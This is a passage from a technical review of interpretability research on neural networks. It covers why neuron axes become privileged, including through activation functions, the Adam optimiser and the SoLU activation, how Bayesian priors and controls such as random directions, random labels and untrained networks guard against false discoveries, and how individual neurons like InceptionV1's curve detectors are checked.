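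Bird showed that an activation function can be enough to produce alignment, and Robinson and Bonner showed that a layer can have special axes without an activation function at its output. These results are compatible if alignment has several causes. The two studies also measured different things. A few neurons that vary much more than the rest could account for most of a prediction without each having a clear meaning, and the strong performance of principal components makes this plausible.

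Robinson and Bonner's results rule out the stronger claim that a layer's axes can be special only if the layer has an activation function at its output. They suggest that the optimiser could be another cause, and the best evidence on that comes from language models.

### Adam and the residual stream

A transformer's residual stream is a natural experiment because no element-wise activation function acts on it, so its coordinates should be arbitrary. But Tim Dettmers found that in large language models a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features lay along random directions, they would spread over many coordinates and no single coordinate would stand out.

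In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause of the alignment. In a model with 200 million parameters, a typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. To measure the effect without choosing a cut-off for outliers, they calculated the kurtosis of the coordinates within each activation vector, not of one coordinate's values across inputs. Random feature directions should give a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the vectors.

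They first tested layer normalisation, which rescales each vector and gives every coordinate its own adjustable scale. A version with one shared scale, which treats all rotations alike, performed just as well and left the outliers in place. Next they tested rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic by rotating the whole trained model, and its performance barely changed.

They then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. These models learned as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of about 3. When all layers shared the same rotation, the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers computed in. When each layer had its own rotation, the outliers almost vanished. This suggests that the outliers arise because the weights of many layers share one set of axes.

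Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the alignment to Adam, the optimiser that trains most transformers. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight affects the error. Adam also divides each weight's change by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. If the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4), gradient descent changes them in the ratio 3 to 4, while Adam changes both by about the same amount. If Adam worked in the rotated axes v and w instead, the same gradient would be (5, 0), so Adam would change the weights only along v, which is again the ratio 3 to 4. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike gradient descent's.

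Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested whether the optimiser causes the alignment. They trained the same 12-million-parameter language model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent and momentum. The excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent and momentum. Both models reached the same loss, so they predicted text equally well, though Adam needed only about one-sixteenth as many steps.

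*From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a comparison without that difference in speed. Its optimiser, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients at random, calculates Adam's step, and rotates the step back. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, this reduced the average kurtosis, excluding the first position in the text, from about 142 to 20. A change to the attention mechanism lowered it further, to 7. Prediction quality hardly changed. The result is strong evidence that Adam's dependence on the axes, and not just faster learning, produces the outliers.

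Adam is not the only factor, however. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reports that outliers shrank greatly when the researchers kept Adam but removed the standard normalisation layers, with other changes to keep training stable. Yet outliers had persisted with a form of normalisation that has no adjustable scales and treats all rotations alike. That form cannot select the neuron axes by itself, so it more likely amplifies a preference from elsewhere, such as Adam.

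None of this shows that the outlier coordinates mean anything. *From Attention to Activation* notes that they seem to be the same whatever the input and suggests that they are a by-product of the optimiser. A set of axes can therefore be privileged without carrying features that people can name.

### A small advantage in 12 language models

De Varda and colleagues tested whether the residual stream's axes also recur across models and match interpretable properties. They applied Khosla and colleagues' rotation method to 12 language models from six families. They left out each sentence's first word or word fragment and its final punctuation to keep a few extreme vectors from inflating the results.

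Pythia-160M was compared with the 11 other models and with a copy trained from different random weights. The average correlation between matched coordinates was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, 0.021 before rounding (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), but it was positive in all 12 comparisons. The original axes also predicted brain responses to sentences better than the rotated axes did, with correlations of 0.065 against 0.054 in one experiment and 0.071 against 0.052 in another. They also matched linguistic features better, including correct grammar and how pleasant a word's meaning is.

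The best rotation de Varda and colleagues found did much better than the original axes on every type of comparison, so much of the structure the models share lies along mixtures of coordinates. They call the original axes "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available.

Most of the advantage came from training. In pairs of Pythia models that started from different random weights, the gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, which could be chance, and 0.014 after training.

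This weakens the argument from activation functions in one respect, because the argument gives no reason to expect the advantage found for the residual stream's axes. Something else can therefore favour a layer's axes, and it may also account for some of the advantage of neurons in image classifiers. *Contravariance Theory* does not explain the residual stream's advantage either. Its proof that networks share axes applies only to neurons that the activation function affects, such as a ReLU neuron whose input is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and no coordinate of the residual stream meets that condition.

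The size of the advantage supports the argument better. The neuron axes of vision networks are closer to the best rotation than the residual stream axes of language models, as we would expect if activation functions were a major cause and other causes had smaller effects. But vision and language models also differ in their data, design and training. A fairer test would compare the residual stream with the MLP neurons of the same language model, since only the neurons have an activation function.

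The residual stream might even get its advantage from those neurons. De Varda and colleagues suggest that some coordinates may receive most of their input from a few MLP neurons, perhaps because Adam adjusts each output weight separately. Those coordinates would then respond much as the neurons do, and the activation function would still be an indirect cause of the advantage. De Varda and colleagues leave this for future work.

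### Other ingredients that favour the neuron axes

Several other common parts of a network also treat neurons separately:

| Ingredient | How it singles out neurons | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Adam and similar optimisers | Scale the step for each weight separately | Replacing or rotating them removes most outliers in the residual stream |
| Per-channel normalisation | Gives each neuron its own scale | Outliers persist without the separate scales |
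| Max pooling | Keeps each channel's highest value within a small area | Not varied alone in these experiments |
| Dropout | Sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training | Not varied alone in these experiments |
| L1 penalty on activations | Penalises the sum of the neurons' absolute activations | Indirect only |
| One output per category | Gives the last layer a fixed set of axes | Not varied alone in these experiments |

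Bird's autoencoders used none of these, so alignment does not require them. They could still strengthen it in ordinary classifiers, though Adam cannot explain the neurons of the original AlexNet, which came two years before Adam.

Max pooling is a more serious alternative explanation for AlexNet, because it acts directly after conv5, the layer that Bau and colleagues rotated. Suppose two neighbouring positions have the activation vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3). Max pooling keeps the higher value for each neuron, giving (3, 3). Measured along v and w, the same vectors are (1.8, −2.4) and (2.4, 1.8), so pooling gives (2.4, 1.8). Rotating back gives (0, 3), which loses the activity of neuron 1. The 80% loss of detectors could therefore arise partly because training fitted the axes to max pooling. Comparing versions of AlexNet with max pooling and with average pooling would help test this, because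 average pooling gives the same result whichever axes are used.

An L1 penalty also favours the neuron axes. The penalty on the vector (1, 0) is 1, but rotating the vector by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and raises the penalty to 1.41. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) suggests that some penalty on the size of activations may matter. In its experiments on artificial data with known underlying factors, networks with ReLU outputs could be slow to align their axes with the factors, and the result depended heavily on the starting weights. So even where an activation function favours the right axes, something more, such as a penalty, may be needed for training to find them.

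### Changing the activation function to make neurons clearer

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues tried to put the argument to practical use. They replaced the activation function in the MLP layers of language models with one designed to discourage mixing:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share. The shares add up to 1, and larger inputs get much larger shares. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so it keeps almost all its length. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) is just as long, but each neuron's share is a quarter, so it becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and keeps only a quarter of its length. SoLU is not strictly element-wise, because each output depends on all the inputs, but it clearly favours the neuron axes.

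SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalisation after it restored their performance. For each of five model sizes, Elhage and colleagues took 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model, and showed raters text passages that strongly activated each neuron. The raters were some of the researchers, and they did not know which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

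In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60% with SoLU. With 240 neurons of each kind, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, which could easily be due to chance with 60 neurons of each kind. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but not SoLU scored about halfway between the 16-layer models with both and with neither, so the activation function accounts for only part of the gain.

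The raters' readiness to see patterns cannot explain the difference, since they judged both kinds of neuron the same way. The experiment shows that the activation function can make neurons easier to interpret, but because the raters saw no random directions, it did not measure how much easier neurons are to interpret than other directions. It also tested only strong activations. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active.

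In the SoLU models, the extra normalisation enlarges vectors that SoLU has shrunk, so features spread over many neurons can still reach later layers. One researcher sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right". Many more of its weak activations were unrelated to those words after normalisation than before. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that SoLU moved some features onto individual neurons and left others spread across many neurons at low activation, where they are harder to see.

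## How the prior changes the evidence a direction needs

Nine top images of dogs should make a viewer more confident that a neuron has a meaning than that a random direction does, because there was already more reason to expect one in the neuron. The activation function favours the neuron axes, and in Bau and colleagues' rotation test, random directions matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than neurons did. Bayes' rule shows how much difference this prior expectation makes.

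### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.75 therefore means odds of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and odds of 3 convert back to a probability of 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

The odds before the test come from the prior, which is the probability assigned, before anyone examines the neuron or direction, that it carries a meaning. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the neuron or direction carries a meaning, divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't.

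To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose half of all neurons are meaningful but only a tenth of random directions are. Suppose also that the top images look coherent with probability 0.9 for a meaningful neuron or direction and 0.3 for a meaningless one. Coherent images then have a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, so seeing them triples the odds that the neuron or direction is meaningful. The odds rise from 1 to 3 for a neuron (a probability of 0.75), but only from 1/9 to 1/3 for a random direction (a probability of 0.25).

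Counting cases gives the same answer:

| | 1,000 neurons | 1,000 random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful, with coherent top images | 450 | 90 |
| Meaningless, with coherent top images | 150 | 270 |
| Share of coherent rows with a meaning | 75% | 25% |

To reach a probability of 0.75, the direction has to go from odds of 1/9 to odds of 3, which takes a likelihood ratio of 27. Three independent tests with a ratio of 3 each would provide it, while the neuron needs only one such test. At any level of confidence, the direction needs a likelihood ratio nine times as large as the neuron's, because its prior odds are one-ninth as large. Reaching 0.95, for example, takes a ratio of 19 for the neuron and 171 for the direction.

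A failed test is stronger evidence here than a passed one. Incoherent top images have a probability of 0.1 if there is a meaning and 0.7 if there is none, so their likelihood ratio is 1/7. They would lower the probability of a meaning to about 0.13 for the neuron and to less than 0.02 for the direction.

A likelihood ratio of 3 may be too high for top images. In the BERT study, annotators found a pattern in 82% of the lists from random directions. Even if a tenth of those directions were meaningful and all of them passed, about 80% of the meaningless ones must have passed too. The likelihood ratio of a pass would then be at most 1/0.8 = 1.25, which raises the probability of being meaningful from 0.5 to 0.56 for a neuron and from 0.1 to 0.12 for a direction. The direction would need 15 independent passes at that ratio to reach 0.75. Top images from an image classifier could be more informative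 than top sentences from BERT, but we can't assume so without also showing viewers images for random directions.

### When a second test adds little

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several tests is valid only if their errors are independent. This means that a meaningless direction that passes one test must be no more likely than other meaningless directions to pass the next.

Showing the same nine images to a second viewer breaks this condition. If a meaningless direction has nine dogs at the top of its list because dogs form a cluster in activation space, the second viewer will see nine dogs too. Suppose that after the first viewer finds the images coherent, the second agrees 95% of the time if the direction is meaningful and 85% of the time if it is not. The second opinion then has a ratio of only 1.12. Together, the two opinions raise the probability that the direction is meaningful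 from 0.1 to 0.27, whereas two independent tests, each with a ratio of 3, would have raised it to 0.5.

The same problem affects a language model's description of those images, or a longer list that includes them. New images from the same dataset are better, but still not an independent test. Two halves of ImageNet's validation set contain the same clusters of dogs, so a theme that comes from clustering will appear in both. Images from a different source are more informative, as the BERT study showed when its neurons' themes changed from one dataset to another. Evidence from the weights, or from removing the direction and watching the output, is more independent still because it doesn't depend on which images rank highest.

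### A fixed list of neurons and an endless supply of directions

In a layer with 256 neurons, a researcher has only 256 neurons to choose from but infinitely many directions, and can keep trying new directions if the first 256 are unsatisfactory.

Even a strict test will probably pass some meaningless candidates if it is run on enough of them. Suppose a test passes only 1% of meaningless candidates. The chance that 256 independent ones all fail is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.08, so the chance that at least one passes is about 0.92. With 459 candidates, that chance exceeds 0.99. A paper that shows only the candidate that passed can therefore look impressive even if the layer contains nothing of interest.

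*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous case of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis tested a great many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, it found some whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper warns that interpretability also risks false discoveries, and that the risk grows with the number of explanations considered.

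By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate that passes a test is meaningful depends on the prior, which is the share of all candidates that are meaningful. Suppose the test passes 90% of meaningful candidates and 1% of meaningless ones, a likelihood ratio of 90. If half of the 256 neurons are meaningful, about 115 meaningful neurons and one or two meaningless ones pass, so nearly all that pass are meaningful. Now suppose a search covers a million directions, 300 of which are meaningful. About 270 meaningful directions and 10,000 meaningless ones pass, so fewer than 3% of those that pass are meaningful. The test is equally strict in both cases, but the prior is 50% for the neurons and only 0.03% for the directions.

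Researchers often adjust for testing many directions with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 256 candidates, a threshold of 0.01 becomes about 0.00004. The count must include every direction that someone looked at, even those dropped after a glance. If nobody kept count, the researcher can choose the best candidate on one set of images and then test only that candidate on other images.

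How a researcher arrived at a direction therefore determines which control it needs:

| Origin of the direction | How it can look meaningful by mistake | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Most directions would pass the same test | Random directions under the same test |
| Picked for looking good | It is the luckiest of many | A count of the candidates and a new test of the winner |
| Fitted to labelled images | It fits chance patterns, or something that accompanies the concept | Refits on random images or labels, and images without the usual background |
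| Learned by a sparse autoencoder | There are thousands of candidates, and the inputs already have structure | Randomised directions and an untrained network |

A direction fixed in advance is the easiest to test, because the test needs no correction for searching through many directions. Such a direction may also warrant a higher prior than a random one. For example, the weights of a neuron in the next layer define a direction before anyone has looked at an image. The prior of 0.1 applies to directions with no such reason for a higher prior.

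### Directions fitted to labels

A researcher can choose a concept and calculate a direction for it instead of searching blindly. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues do this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) by training a linear classifier to distinguish the activation vectors of photographs of a concept, such as striped things, from those of random photographs. The concept activation vector, or concept vector, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Some of their experiments used only 30 photographs of the concept.

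Their method, TCAV, then measures whether the network's answers depend on that direction. For a picture x of a zebra, it calculates how fast the network's score for "zebra" rises as the activation vector φ(x) moves along the concept vector v:

S(x) = ∇h(φ(x)) · v,

where h is the zebra score as a function of the layer's activations, and ∇h lists how fast it changes with each one. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Among other results, stripes turned out to matter for zebras and the colour red for fire engines.

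Any set of photographs produces a vector, even a set chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the vector many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random photographs. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5, with a Bonferroni correction for two tests. This removes concept vectors whose effect depends on which random photographs served as the contrast.

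The test is weaker than 500 repetitions suggest, because every fit uses the same photographs of the concept. Thirty random photographs would also differ from the average photograph by chance, and that difference would affect every fit. In the simplest case, where the vector is the difference between the averages of two equally large sets, two fits that share a random "concept" set have a typical dot product of about 0.5. Their scores can then tend to fall on the same side of 0.5 even though the photographs share no concept. With 500 runs, even a small shift in the average score becomes statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 is more than three standard errors from 0.5.

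A stricter control puts random photographs in the concept's place too and repeats the whole procedure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general formula for such comparisons:

p = (1 + number of random runs that score at least as high) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of random runs. With 20 random runs, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number can be useful.

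Another option is to keep the inputs and randomise their labels. Hewitt and Liang introduced this idea for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. One set of activations in their study gave about the same accuracy as a random baseline but much higher selectivity.

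*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the two tasks differ in more than meaning. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best probe for the control only memorises each word's label. The choice of control also affects how far a result stands out. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its directions in a language model with random labels and with random directions, and finds that the two controls differ more in spread than in average. A score 0.2 above the control's average is remarkable if the standard deviation of the control scores is 0.05, but not if it is 0.15.

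None of these controls deals with features that merely accompany the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues examined this problem in ResNet-50 with 148 kinds of object. For each, they fitted a concept vector to 50 images with the object and 50 without. Every vector separated its training images perfectly, but this is weak evidence because the layer has far more than 100 dimensions. With 99 or more dimensions, some direction and threshold can separate almost any 100 points, whatever their labels.

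The vectors averaged 81% accuracy on new images, where guessing would give 50%. To find out what the horse vector had learned, for example, the researchers collected images it had wrongly accepted as containing a horse and fitted a second vector to them. They did this for all 148 objects, and the second vectors averaged 74% accuracy at detecting them, even though the training images for each second vector were not supposed to contain its object. The two vectors for an object typically had a dot product of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

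Some of the wrongly accepted images may have contained the object without a label, which would make the 74% less surprising. But another test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images, accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. The unnatural look of the altered images could explain some of that drop. Still, accuracy for vectors fitted to the object's outline fell only from 63% to 59%, so the ordinary vectors probably relied heavily on roads, grass and other surroundings.

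A vector that detects pasture instead of horses would pass TCAV's test, because pasture accompanies horses in every batch. It would also have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, which is too generous for images. The second vectors of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues would have an average selectivity of about 24 percentage points, since any classifier is only about 50% accurate on new images with shuffled labels. A fitted direction therefore has to be tested on images that show the concept without its usual surroundings, or the surroundings without the concept.

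### Learned directions and untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so they can't pick up a correlation between a label and a background. But they produce many directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained some with 73,728 directions on the language model Gemma 2. If all were meaningless, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would pass about 737 of them.

In one experiment, Korznikov and colleagues picked the direction that best predicted each of several properties of a text, such as its language or sentiment, and measured how accurate each direction was. The fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.72, and a version whose decoder directions stayed fixed at random values averaged 0.69. Guessing would give 0.5. They point out that among tens of thousands of directions, some will match a group of concepts by chance.

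Their baselines were only partly random, since training could still adjust which inputs activated each fixed direction. The trained autoencoders also beat these baselines more often than the small gap suggests. Their advantage was statistically significant in 21 of the 30 comparisons on this task, and in 20 of the 30 where the researchers used the directions to edit what the model knew about, say, a city. So the tests can detect that training helps, but a high score is only weak evidence that a particular direction is meaningful.

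Artificial data allows a more direct test because its features are known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions and trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 directions, to recover them. When some features were much rarer than others, all four kinds accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three kinds recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. If real networks are similar, the prior for a learned direction could be as low as the 0.1 assumed for a random one.

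Another control randomises the network instead of the autoencoder. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* does this with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaces the values in every weight matrix with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the originals. For each version of a model, the researchers trained new autoencoders and had a language model describe 100 directions from each. The language model then judged from each description whether marked words in other passages activated the direction.

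The scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped in the largest model, but the trained network scored higher in the smallest. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but replaced a word's embedding with new random numbers every time the word appeared. This suggests that much of the apparent meaning was already in the input. A random layer turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word even though the network has learned nothing.

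The directions in randomised networks mostly responded to one or a few words, whereas those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words. The study therefore shows only that the usual score misses this difference, not that the autoencoders found nothing in trained networks.

Untrained networks are also a useful comparison for fitted directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations, and repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. A probe that fails this comparison may still have found real information, because the words themselves carry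 a good deal of it and random layers preserve some, but its accuracy is not evidence that training put the information there.

Evidence from vision is thinner. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random-weight autoencoders for CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. For each direction, they viewed images that activated it most strongly and images that activated it less. Some trained directions in the third and ninth layers had clearer themes, but many in the fifth and seventh were ambiguous, and trained directions were not always sharply different from random ones. They judged the images by eye and reported no rates. For single neurons, the control goes back to Le and colleagues, who compared their face detector with the best neuron in the same network before training.

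### Is the prior circular?

If the 0.5 for neurons came from counting how many have coherent top images, the count has to leave out the neuron being tested. Otherwise, that neuron's images would be used twice, first to help set the prior and then as a test of the neuron.

A subtler problem is that the share of neurons with coherent top images is not the share with a meaning. If a share π is meaningful, the assumed error rates imply that

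share with coherent top images = 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π).

In Zhou and colleagues' study, around 60% of units passed. Setting the left side of the equation to 0.6 gives π = 0.5. But if meaningless units passed 50% of the time instead of 30%, the same pass rate would give π = 0.25. So we can't determine from a high pass rate alone whether many neurons are meaningful or the test is lenient.

Other evidence has to settle whether neurons deserve a higher prior than random directions. Network Dissection doesn't depend on whether a viewer finds a row of images coherent. It found five concepts on neurons for every one on random directions, which happens to match the ratio between priors of 0.5 and 0.1, though it may exaggerate the gap. Matching neurons across separately trained networks needs no human judgement, and it also favours the neuron axes. Both results support a higher prior for neurons, but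 they don't determine its value.

The exact value matters less than one might fear:

| Prior for the direction | After one coherent row | Ratio needed to reach 0.75 | Independent tests with a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 27 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 297 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 2,997 | 8 |

Because likelihood ratios multiply, correcting for a small prior that was overestimated tenfold needs only two or three extra tests. The tests must be independent, though, and six or eight independent tests of one direction are hard to find.

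### Does the prior vary by layer?

The prior for neurons almost certainly rises with depth. In the AlexNet that Bau and colleagues studied, people could interpret 49% of neurons in the second convolutional layer and 76% in the fifth. With those rates as priors, a coherent row of pictures would raise the probability that a neuron carries meaning to 0.74 in the second layer and 0.90 in the fifth. These rates have the same weakness as those of Zhou and colleagues, because nobody showed the raters random directions from each layer. The prior for random directions may also rise with depth, if later layers gather pictures of the same class into tighter clusters.

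The argument for expecting neurons to carry meaning rests mainly on the activation function. Where no activation function acts, as in the running sum of ConvNeXt, the prior for neurons should be closer to that for other directions. The two need not be equal, because the optimiser can also favour the neuron axes.

The effect of fitted directions also varies by layer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted vectors for "dog" at different layers of a network. Moving along these vectors raised the network's scores for dog breeds at most layers, but had no clear effect at several late layers, even though linear classifiers generally separate concepts better at later layers. A researcher should therefore set the prior separately for each layer, and shouldn't choose a layer by a linear classifier's accuracy alone.

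### Does the prior excuse weak evidence?

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that work on single neurons relies too much on intuition. A striking picture makes researchers feel they understand a neuron, whether or not it represents the neuron fairly, and they may pick the best examples without meaning to. Many studies have no baseline, and finding a selective neuron reveals little about how the network works. A high prior that neurons carry meaning could make these problems worse, because researchers would more readily accept what they already expected.

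A coherent row of top images is not enough evidence to name a neuron, even if the neuron's prior probability of having a meaning is 0.5. The images raise that probability to 0.75, so one in four such neurons has no meaning. In a layer of 256 neurons, about 154 would have coherent top images, and a catalogue that named them all would include about 38 that have no meaning. Raising a neuron's probability above 0.95 takes three independent tests, the same number a random direction needs to reach 0.75.

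The prior also supports only the claim that a neuron has some meaning, not any particular meaning. The GoogLeNet neuron whose images looked like dogs' heads seemed on closer inspection to respond to fur. If "dog" and "fur" predict the same top images equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and no number of such images will favour one over the other. Distinguishing them requires an image for which they predict different responses, such as a dog with no visible fur. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that Bayesian methods in general leave the probability spread among explanations that fit the data equally well.

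A neuron's having a meaning also doesn't imply that the network depends on it. Leavitt and Morcos cite experiments on class selectivity, which measures how much a neuron's response differs between categories such as "Pomeranian" and "tennis ball". Networks with more selective neurons did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse. When Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, accuracy barely fell and sometimes improved. They suggest that selective neurons may be a distraction. These results are strong evidence against assuming that a neuron matters because it prefers one category, but weaker evidence against meaningful neurons in general. A curve detector, for example, responds to curves in many categories and so can have low class selectivity.

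Leavitt and Morcos propose that researchers make predictions that could fail. If a network relies on single neurons for curves, silencing a curve neuron should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neuron is. If it relies more on mixtures of neurons, silencing a curve direction that isn't aligned with any single neuron should lower accuracy more than silencing single neurons does. Finding the second result across many features would be a reason to lower the prior for neurons. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that research based on interventions is now closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, though its hypotheses are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. The paper calls for a unit that stays the same across experiments, effects that researchers can predict, and a clear criterion for failure.

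## Checking a neuron and testing a direction, step by step

Researchers have six main ways to check what a neuron responds to and whether the network uses it. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they examine the images that activate it most, its whole range of activation, its response to synthetic stimuli, its incoming weights, its outgoing weights, and the effect of removing it. All of these except examining incoming weights also work on an arbitrary direction. Unlike a neuron, a direction that mixes the outputs of several neurons has no incoming weights, bias or threshold of its own.

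The best worked example is a family of ten curve detectors in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at a different orientation. *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 article by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, focuses on one of them, neuron 379.

### Top images and optimised images

Many of the images that most activate neuron 379 show clocks, so from these alone "clock" would be as good a name as "curve". Optimised images help because everything in them is there to raise the activation. Those made for the curve detectors always showed curves, even when the search also rewarded images for differing from one another. They also contained small lines at right angles to the curve. Cammarata and colleagues are not sure why, but one possibility is that many curves in photographs have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or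 the marks on a clock's rim.

Optimised images, like top images, work equally well for a direction.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well such images help people predict what activates a channel of InceptionV1. Participants saw images that activated the channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. A second experiment with 23 people gave similar results, and experts did no better than laypeople.

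These scores are close to an upper limit, because both new photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range. The experiment also didn't test random directions, so we can't tell how much of the 92% is specific to neurons.

Optimised images can also be completely wrong about a neuron. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose optimised image shows a doughnut. They started with a feather unit F and a doughnut unit D, and added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by optimisation. With a large constant k, the new unit in effect computes

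A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)).

On a photograph, the first term is zero, so A copies F, while during optimisation the second term is zero, so A copies D. When Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which uses no classifier, gave all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same optimised image and left accuracy unchanged. Tracing A's incoming weights would reveal the extra circuit, which is one reason to rank weights above pictures as evidence.

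In their next experiment, they used an unmodified network, InceptionV1. They fed it the optimised image for each class in the last layer and compared the activations with those for photographs of the same class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for the optimised image differed from those for the photographs about as much as those for photographs of other classes did. The optimised image therefore excites the final unit largely by a different route from the photographs. The experiment covered only last-layer units, and a curve detector has far fewer layers below it in which the routes could diverge.

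Geirhos and colleagues also prove that a function's highest and lowest points reveal very little about the rest of it. For example, if the function is a weighted sum of pixels, each between 0 and 1, the image that maximises it has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative. That image shows the sign of every weight but not its size. For neural networks in general, knowing the two extremes doesn't guarantee that someone can predict even whether a new image's activation will be nearer the top or the bottom. The proof applies to both neurons and directions, but it concerns the worst case, and Borowski's participants did much better than chance with optimised images. It still supports Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use these images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

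### The whole range of activation

Neuron 379 is active in only 11% of cases. Before ReLU, its average value is about −200, and strong activations are exponentially rarer than weak ones. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, to find out what the neuron responds to at every level of activation. The sample contained equal numbers of images from each activation band, so that rare strong responses were well represented.

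The labels changed with activation as expected. Curves like the one in the optimised image gave the strongest activations, and curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle gave weaker ones. Straight lines and images without arcs gave values near zero, and curves facing another way gave the most negative values.

But weak activations are so much more common that most images labelled as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all. *Curve Detectors* therefore weights each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency, as a rough measure of how much it affects later layers. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. Some of the remaining 45% may come from mislabelled images, since a closer look at what had activated the neuron revealed faint curves in many images labelled as unrelated. This explanation is plausible, but the people looking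 for faint curves expected to find them, and only one person labelled the images.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured directly how much the top images matter. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They then worked out what share of the total change came from the images that most activated the channel:

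| Most activating images | Share of all images | Share of the channel's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77% |

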